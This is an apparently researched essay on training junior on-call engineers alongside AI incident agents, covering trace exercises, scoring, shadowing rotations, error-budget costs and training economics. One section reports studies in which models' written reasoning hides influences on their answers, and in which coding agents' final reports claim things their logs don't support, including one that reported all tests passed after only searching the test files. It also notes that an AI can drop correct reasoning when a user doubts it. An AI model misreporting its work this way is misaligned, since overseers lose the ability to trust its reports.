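| A release began at 14:02 and has reached half the search servers | If I'm wrong, the other half will be slow too. Compare them | Counted requests to the service that holds stock levels, and found they had doubled |
| Both halves are equally slow, and requests to the stock service have doubled | Customers may be searching more, or the software may be repeating unanswered requests. Count customers' searches | Decided that demand had risen, and added 20 search servers |
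| Customers' searches have not risen, and latency is now 1,600 milliseconds | The software is repeating requests. Limit the repeats | Escalated to the engineer on call, who limited the repeats |

After each step, she writes down where her reasoning differs from the agent's and what evidence would settle the difference. At the end, the instructor gives her the verified cause. A backup job had slowed the stock service, so the search servers kept repeating their requests. The 20 new servers made things worse because they started with no saved stock levels and had to request them all.

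The exercise works only if the learner can run queries that the agent never tried. Otherwise she can only follow the agent's path, and she would never have compared the two halves of the servers. So her team has to store the measurements as well as the trace. In his slides *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP*, Theofilos Papapanagiotou of Amazon (not the Papapanagiotou who co-wrote Google's white paper) proposes giving people and agents the same tools and data. In his example, a person looking at a graph sees a 10-minute drop in traffic and an agent sees a 12-minute one. If both read the same graph, a learner can check which is right.

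The feedback should also explain why her first idea was tempting. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 628 people. Some were told how the AI's choice differed from the one a person would probably make, and others got explanations that only justified the AI's choice. The first group became better at making decisions alone. Here, the instructor might say that it was sensible to suspect the release because it began eight minutes before the slowdown, but that a faulty release would not have slowed servers it hadn't reached.

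Last, the learner writes the policy change. She might require an agent to show that customers are sending more requests before it adds servers to handle high load. If customers aren't sending more, the agent would have to look for repeated requests and ask a person. This step goes beyond debugging practice because she has to turn one mistake into a rule for cases she hasn't seen.

### Scoring the exercise

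A team needs to score the learner's diagnosis, method and policy separately. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a similar distinction in *JustDiag!*, where they tested a diagnostic system on 66 real incidents and scored its final answers separately from its process. The system keeps a record of evidence, competing hypotheses, contradictions and next checks. It did better on both answers and process than a version without the record, but it reached a final answer slightly less often because it left more uncertain cases open. A learner should also get credit for saying that the evidence doesn't yet settle the question.

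For the diagnosis, she could give a probability for each possible cause after every step. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between her probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the real cause and 0 for the others:

Brier score = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is her probability for cause *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if that was the real cause and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Suppose that after the alert she gives 60% to the release, 20% to higher demand, 10% to a slow service elsewhere and 10% to anything else. The slow service was the real cause, so she scores 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.81 + 0.01 = 1.22. After comparing the servers, she changes these to 5%, 35%, 50% and 10% and scores 0.39.

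Her first score is worse than the 0.75 she would have got by giving each cause 25%. But if releases cause 60% of such alerts, her estimate was sensible and she was unlucky. The team should therefore average her scores over many cases and pick most of those cases at random, because she would learn the wrong base rates from a set of unusually interesting incidents.

An experienced engineer could score her method by judging whether each query could distinguish between the remaining explanations. Comparing the two halves of the servers would score well, while another graph of the same latency would not. The team should never score her by how closely she agrees with the agent, because in this case that would reward her for adding 20 servers.

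The learner should test the policy on other stored incidents, including some in which adding servers was right. Suppose adding servers made things worse in 4 of 12 incidents and was right in the other 8. A rule that the agent must always ask first would give a person the chance to prevent all 4 mistakes, but would delay the 8 correct repairs. If the learner's policy catches 3 of the mistakes and delays only 1 correct repair, it is probably better, depending on how much harm the remaining mistake would do.

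### Stated reasons and logged actions

The AWS narrator says the team can replay an agent's decision "at full fidelity" because the trace preserves its reasoning. Real traces record the text the model wrote, which may not reflect the reasoning that produced its decision.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often AI models' written reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. He gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to an answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. By a rougher count based on keywords, models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their working but only 28.6% of the time in the answer they gave the user. A junior who reads only an agent's final explanation could therefore miss an influence that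 its working mentions.

Young's questions came from exams rather than incidents, and the rates depend on how researchers classify the text. In his earlier work, three methods of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. As of 2026, no single rate applies to all models, because the rate varies with how developers trained the model and what influenced it. Researchers also disagree about how much this matters. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can help people oversee a model even when it is incomplete.

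Readers can also misjudge reasoning that did affect the result. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from models' solutions to simple maths problems and had the models regenerate a later sentence. A removed sentence had mattered if the later sentence's meaning changed. Eighty people tried to pick the sentence that mattered from four options. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Taking longer didn't help, and people who expected to do well did no better than the rest. In one question, the right answer was a filler remark about breaking the problem down, which a reader looking for logic would be unlikely to choose.

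Engineers can still learn to debug from a trace that may not show how the model reached its answer, just as students learn from a textbook proof that doesn't show how the mathematician found it. For example, if a release went to only half of the servers and measurements show that both halves were slow, the release is unlikely to be the cause, whatever happened inside the model.

The accuracy of a trace matters more for policy, because an engineer who writes a rule needs to predict what the agent will do next time. In the AWS postmortem, the team changed a weighting because the trace suggested that the agent had given one signal too little weight. If something else caused the decision, the change might fix nothing. The team could test its explanation by strengthening that signal in the stored incident and rerunning the agent several times to see whether the decision changes.

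Logged tool calls are firmer evidence than stated reasons because the software that runs the tools, not the model, records them. A learner can check whether a query ran, what it returned and whether the result supports the agent's claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' statements with their logged actions in 5,851 real sessions. The agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But some claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files. When agents departed from their plans, their reports also tended to resemble the plans more than what they had done.

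What an agent says it will do may be more reliable over a single step. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play simulated poker. One model's actions contradicted its stated decisions only 0.7% of the time, and another's did so 1.4% of the time. Mismatches between the models' reasoning and their decisions were more common. If operations agents behave similarly, juniors should spend less time checking whether an agent did what it said it would do and more time asking whether its decision followed from the evidence.

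### Has anyone tested this on engineers?

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether studying agents' traces makes engineers better at handling incidents or writing policy, though some researchers have studied how well people understand traces. The twelve practitioners interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026), eight of them software engineers, found that existing traces gave them limited evidence for trusting what an agent had done. *AgentStepper* (2026) had twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates interpret agents' traces and look for bugs, and half of the participants used a special debugging tool. That study tested whether the tool makes traces easier to understand, but not whether reading traces improves a person's own debugging.

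*AgentForge* (2026) is closer to training. Its novices worked alongside agents to practise roles in software repair, such as planning a fix or reviewing code, but they didn't study records of past work.

The closest study of on-call work is *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026). Eight engineers at one company had a brief training session on reading an agent's output, and for eight weeks the agent worked on every incident they were responsible for. The researchers asked whether this would improve the team's runbooks (written instructions for handling incidents), not whether the engineers became better at diagnosis.

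## Supervised rotations of manual work

Exercises with simulated incidents and stored traces are mostly safe, because learners can't make a real outage worse. For the same reason, the exercises don't teach them to make decisions while customers are waiting. The AWS narrator's team also uses supervised rotations, in which juniors do this work by hand, but the narrator doesn't explain how they run. Google has published a detailed account of how its engineers start on-call work, and a company could adapt it to include an agent.

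### From watching to working alone

A new engineer on Google's Search team starts with an on-call learning checklist. Each section covers one part of the system and lists the documents to read, the people who know it best, and what she must know before moving on, such as how to undo a release. A mentor checks her answers to questions about how the service works. As she completes sections, her access can grow from only viewing the system to changing it.

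Next she shadows the engineer on call. The alerting system sends her a copy of each alert, at first only during business hours. She can investigate without time pressure because somebody else is responsible, and afterwards they go through the reasoning together. If the incident needs a postmortem, she helps write it. Google warns against having her write it alone, because she might conclude that postmortems are a chore for beginners.

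Some teams then swap the roles, which Google calls reverse shadowing. The learner takes every alert. The experienced engineer diagnoses the incident independently without changing anything, but can give hints or step in. When the learner is ready, she goes on call by herself, and some teams give her a final exam first.

Petoff, van Winkel and colleagues (2019) add in *Training Site Reliability Engineers* that shadowing gives the experienced engineers confidence in the newcomer. They also report that other work easily displaces training at Google. More than 99% of new engineers complete an orientation programme in their second week, but only 50% complete the classes on incident management and preparing for on-call work a few months later. They attribute this partly to impatient managers. A rotation that takes months would face the same pressure from managers.

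Google's *On-Call*, a chapter from a later book on SRE, describes a new team in Mountain View that had to take over three services within three months. Most SRE teams at Google don't expect new hires to be ready for on-call work until they have been there for three to nine months. Four of the team's seven members were new to the company and a fifth was new to SRE. After two months, the three who already worked at Google shadowed the team they were replacing. A month later they took over, with the old team as backup, and the four new hires then shadowed them before joining the rota.

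Google says the services stayed reliable and the team cut machine costs by 40%. This is the company's own account of its success and has no comparison group, and the team had also done role-playing exercises and studied past incidents. Still, it suggests that people can learn this work in months, at least when they have experienced colleagues to watch and enough incidents to share.

### When a machine does the trainees' work

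In surgery, machines have already taken over the trainee's part in this kind of training. Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) compares how residents, the doctors training to be surgeons, learned traditional open surgery and robotic surgery. Beane, who studies technology and work, spent two years observing at five hospitals and interviewed people at 13 others. He watched hundreds of operations, according to his article for The Conversation.

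In open surgery, residents learned well by gradually taking a larger part in operations. This fits Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's account of apprenticeship, in which newcomers learn by doing minor but real tasks and move on to more important ones. A resident who holds tissue aside or closes a wound is useful, so the surgeon has a reason to involve her even if he isn't thinking about her education.

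A surgeon at a robot's console needs much less help from another person to control the instruments. Residents were still present, but they had far less to do. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that they get "ten to twenty times less practice". The drop in the earlier invented example, from 60 incidents a year to 3, is close to this.

Only a minority of residents became competent with the robot, largely by going around the approved training. They specialised in robotic surgery early and so got less broad training. They rehearsed away from the operating theatre, for example with simulators and videos. They also found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision, which Beane calls "undersupervised struggle".

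Beane's study can't show that these practices made the residents competent, because the residents who sought them out may already have been the most able or determined. It does show that official training can continue after learners have stopped getting much practice. A company might likewise keep juniors on the on-call rota while its agents resolve nearly every incident.

Agents also take over the minor tasks first. A junior engineer on call used to help by searching logs, watching a graph or writing the timeline, but agents now do all of these quickly. If she has no official way to practise, she might switch off an agent to try a repair herself. A resident who needed practice at least had a surgeon somewhere in the building, but the engineer's experiment might go unnoticed until it failed. It is safer for the company to give her some of the work openly.

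### Putting an agent into the rotation

To give an engineer practice in manual work, the company has to send her some incidents that an agent could have resolved. Suppose 2% of requests to a photo service start failing. An agent with read-only access spends two minutes gathering evidence, as Google's AI Alert does, and judges the fault mild and suitable for a learner. It then sends her the alert without its findings.

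She investigates with the ordinary tools while an experienced engineer watches. The agent continues its investigation but shows the results only to the experienced engineer, who can then tell whether she is just slow or about to do something harmful. The agent takes over if the fault isn't fixed after 20 minutes or if the share of failing requests passes 4%. She writes down her own diagnosis before she sees the agent's.

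The agent has to investigate first because nobody knows how serious an incident is when the alert arrives. If every alert went straight to the learner, she would occasionally face the start of a major outage. But when the agent goes first, the company may already have its answer while the learner is still looking, and customers are then waiting partly so that she can learn. That wait is easier to justify for a slow photo upload than for a failed payment.

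Part of the expert's job in reverse shadowing is to diagnose the incident without touching anything. The silent agent does this too, and could do it for every learner at once. It can't replace the expert, though, because agents still make mistakes, and because an expert can see when a learner is stuck and later explain why the learner's first idea was tempting. The expert may also find it hard not to give hints after seeing the agent's answer. One solution is for the expert to commit to a diagnosis before looking at the agent's, which also gives the expert some practice.

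A junior also has to learn to work with an agent that may be wrong. At first she is probably better off working without it, since people in the experiments on AI advice learned little when they received a recommended answer. Later in the rotation, the agent could show her its diagnosis after she has written her own, and she could decide which to follow.

If the learner changes the system before handing an incident back, for example by moving traffic to other servers, the agent's diagnosis may be out of date. She should therefore make changes through the control system that the agent uses, which can dry-run her repairs and record them.

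The shadowing stage of Google's programme is also harder to preserve, because a learner can shadow an experienced engineer only if that engineer still handles incidents. Some of the incidents held back from the agent would therefore have to go to experts while juniors watch, which would benefit both groups.

### What it costs

Companies usually set a target for reliability, and the downtime it allows is called the error budget. A target of 99.9% allows 0.1% of a 30-day month, or 43.2 minutes of full outage. A partial outage uses the budget in proportion to the share of requests it affects:

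budget used = extra minutes × share of requests affected

In an example with invented numbers, an incident takes 20 minutes longer by hand than with an agent and affects 2% of requests. The extra time uses 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 minutes of the budget. Ten such incidents in a month use 4 minutes, or about 9% of the budget.

The table compares this with a single severe incident that also takes 20 minutes longer but affects half of all requests, so it uses 10 minutes. Google's new team had the 99.98% target.

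| Monthly target | Full outage allowed | Used by ten mild incidents | Used by one severe incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 43.2 min | 9% | 23% |
| 99.98% | 8.6 min | 46% | 116% |
| 99.99% | 4.3 min | 93% | 231% |

At a 99.9% target, ten mild incidents fit within the error budget unless the service already uses it up. At 99.99%, the same ten incidents would use nearly the whole budget, so the company could let learners handle perhaps one or two a month. One severe incident would use more of the budget than ten mild ones at any target, so learners shouldn't lead severe incidents, though they can shadow them.

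Averages can also hide harm concentrated on a few customers. If the 2% of requests all come from one hospital, that hospital has a complete outage for 20 extra minutes, although the average for the whole service barely changes. A sensible rotation policy would exclude faults that severely affect a few customers.

The arithmetic also fails for fast cascades, because the share of failing requests doesn't stay at 2%. Suppose it doubles every five minutes. After 20 minutes, 32% of requests are failing and the incident has used about 2.2 minutes of the budget, more than five times as much as a steady fault would have. The 4% limit in the example would return the incident to the agent after five minutes, but that may be too late for a metastable failure. In systems with a known risk of metastable failure, such as an overloaded cache, the company should have learners practise on simulations instead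 of live incidents.

Staff time may well cost more than the extra downtime. Google found that an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, the repair, the postmortem and fixing any related bugs. Ten incidents a month would take a learner 60 hours. If an expert spends another two hours on each (an invented figure), the total is 80 hours, or two working weeks. The rotation is meant to give the learner those hours of practice, but a manager will notice that an agent could have resolved the same incidents without either person.

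Some companies also have too few incidents to share. Krafton, for example, had only 107 in 2024. If half were mild and they arrived evenly through the week, about 13 mild incidents would have fallen within a 40-hour working week that year. That might be enough to train one junior, but not five. The real number is probably higher, because engineers release changes during working hours, but there would still be too few. A small company would have to rely more on simulation, or count smaller problems that nobody normally records as incidents.

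### Manual flying on ordinary flights

Airlines accept a similar trade-off when pilots fly by hand with passengers aboard. Help Net Security's *AI took more than junior developer jobs and the bill comes later* describes SAFO 13002, a safety alert in which the Federal Aviation Administration advises airlines to preserve opportunities for manual flying so that pilots keep the skills they don't use when the autopilot is flying. Such alerts are not binding, unlike the simulator requirements for US airlines.

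Help Net Security draws a parallel with US nuclear plants, where a federal regulation requires operators to practise emergency responses in simulators. Nobody would cause an emergency in a working reactor for practice, but a pilot can switch off the autopilot on a clear day, with a colleague monitoring and ready to help, and switch it back on if the work becomes too demanding. Handling a mild software incident is more like flying manually on a clear day than responding to a reactor emergency, because the learner can hand the incident back and undo many of her changes.

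The pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues did well at controlling the aircraft by hand, which most of them still practised, and much worse at beacon navigation, which none of them practised. This is consistent with the advice to keep flying by hand, though the study didn't test that advice. It also suggests that a rotation could fail if the agent finds the cause and the learner only types the commands, because she would be practising the equivalent of moving the controls when she needs to do the diagnosis herself.

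The aviation guidance is for people who already have the skill, so it supports rotations for veterans more directly than for juniors. Veterans may need only an occasional incident to stay in practice, but beginners need many, and both groups would compete for the same few incidents.

### Preceptors and task routing

Two proposals address how to supervise juniors and which tasks to give them. In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Russinovich and Hanselman, both senior figures at Microsoft, propose that companies assign juniors to preceptors, experienced engineers who teach them on real product teams. LeadDev notes that they borrowed the idea from nursing. They write mainly about coding, but their reasons apply to on-call work too.

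Russinovich and Hanselman describe an agent that tried to fix a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The agent added a short delay to the code. A delay can stop the crash from appearing in tests without fixing the bug, so a junior might accept it. When an engineer challenged the agent, it responded that its reasoning was wrong. But they warn that AI can also abandon correct reasoning when a user doubts it. A junior therefore can't find out whether the fix is sound by challenging the agent, and needs help from someone who knows how such bugs work.

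In their proposal, each preceptor would have three to five learners for at least a year. Learners would take part in debugging, reviewing and directing the AI, and the company would judge them by what they learned rather than how much they produced. In a special mode, the coding assistant would ask a learner questions before writing code, quiz her on key decisions and track her strengths and weaknesses. Preceptors would read her conversations with the assistant to see what she hadn't understood.

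A ratio of three to five learners per preceptor may work for code, which can wait until the preceptor is free, but in a live incident an expert should probably watch one learner at a time. A junior who knows that her assessor will read the conversations may stop asking basic questions. Some companies might therefore need someone other than her teacher to decide on her promotion.

Russinovich and Hanselman have no results yet, and nobody else seems to have published any from a preceptor scheme in software. They cite MIT research in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT remembered less of them minutes later. This supports their claim that learners should do some of the thinking themselves, but the research did not test whether preceptors help.

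In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest that a system that divides work between people and agents should sometimes give a person a task that an agent would do more efficiently, purely to maintain the person's skill. They also propose "curriculum-aware task routing" for juniors. The system would track each junior's progress and choose tasks just beyond what she can do alone. Agents would help her at first, perhaps by supplying a template, and withdraw this help as she improved.

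For example, if a learner in the photo service had already fixed three failed certificate renewals, the system would give the fourth to the agent or to someone newer, and reserve a slow database or an unexplained rise in errors for her. This could help people learn more from a small number of incidents. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this way of assigning work to having people passively shadow agents. They also suggest asking experts to explain their judgements or predict what could go wrong, which a learner on call could do before each repair.

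They haven't tested the idea, and it would be difficult to apply when incidents are rare. If a learner has solved three of four database faults, her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 19% and 99% (the exact 95% confidence interval). A routing system couldn't reliably predict from so few results whether the next fault would be too easy or too hard for her. It would need other evidence, such as her results in simulations or the opinion of someone who had watched her work. The agent's errors would also affect the routing, because its first guess at the cause determines which learner gets the incident.

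No company seems to have published results from a rotation in which learners take real incidents that agents could have handled. The Mountain View team shows that the older version can work, and the senior engineer in South Korea describes a similar progression for coding, in which newcomers start on trivial corrections. Neither account covers how well someone learns when an agent could do the job faster.

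### Who pays for the training

The shortage of results may have an economic cause. A company pays for a junior's training, but she can take the skill to another company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of supervised rotations costs $60,000 per junior in staff time and slower repairs, and raises the value of her work by $40,000 a year. If the skill is just as useful elsewhere, a competitor that trains nobody can offer her up to $40,000 a year more. Her employer has to match the offer or lose her, and either way it doesn't recover the $60,000.

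The employer does better if part of the skill is useful only at that company. The engineer may know which of the company's graphs are misleading, or why a particular disk is empty. If this knowledge accounts for $15,000 of the $40,000, competitors can offer at most $25,000 more. The employer keeps $15,000 a year by matching them and recovers its costs in four years. In practice it may keep more, because changing jobs takes effort and not every competitor will notice how good she is. But if agents improve so much that the employer no longer needs her skill after three years, it loses $15,000.

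The junior could also pay for her own training by accepting a lower salary while she learns. That would protect the employer, but she would give up income for a skill that may lose its value, and many people couldn't afford to do that.

Russinovich and Hanselman sum up the current incentive as "Hire seniors, automate juniors". This policy can be reasonable for each company and still leave all of them short of experienced engineers later. The shortage would raise experienced engineers' pay, making training more valuable but also giving competitors a stronger reason to hire away anyone who had completed it.

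Hiring data are consistent with fewer openings for juniors. Russinovich and Hanselman cite a roughly 13% fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) puts employment for this age group in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. Help Net Security reports a 43% fall in Korean IT job postings between 2023 and 2024, and a 27.5% fall in US programmer employment over roughly the same period. US statistics count programmers separately from software developers, so the last figure is a poor guide to the whole profession, and none of these figures is specific to on-call engineers. The data also don't isolate the cause, and interest rates and earlier overhiring may explain some of the decline.

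Russinovich and Hanselman argue that senior engineers have a professional responsibility to teach, and that companies should accept lower output at first. LeadDev's summary also presents mentoring as a way to retain talent, which would help an employer recover the cost if people stay where they learn. Both arguments depend on a company choosing to spend money that its competitors can save. US airlines face less of this problem with simulator training, because the law requires all of them to provide it.
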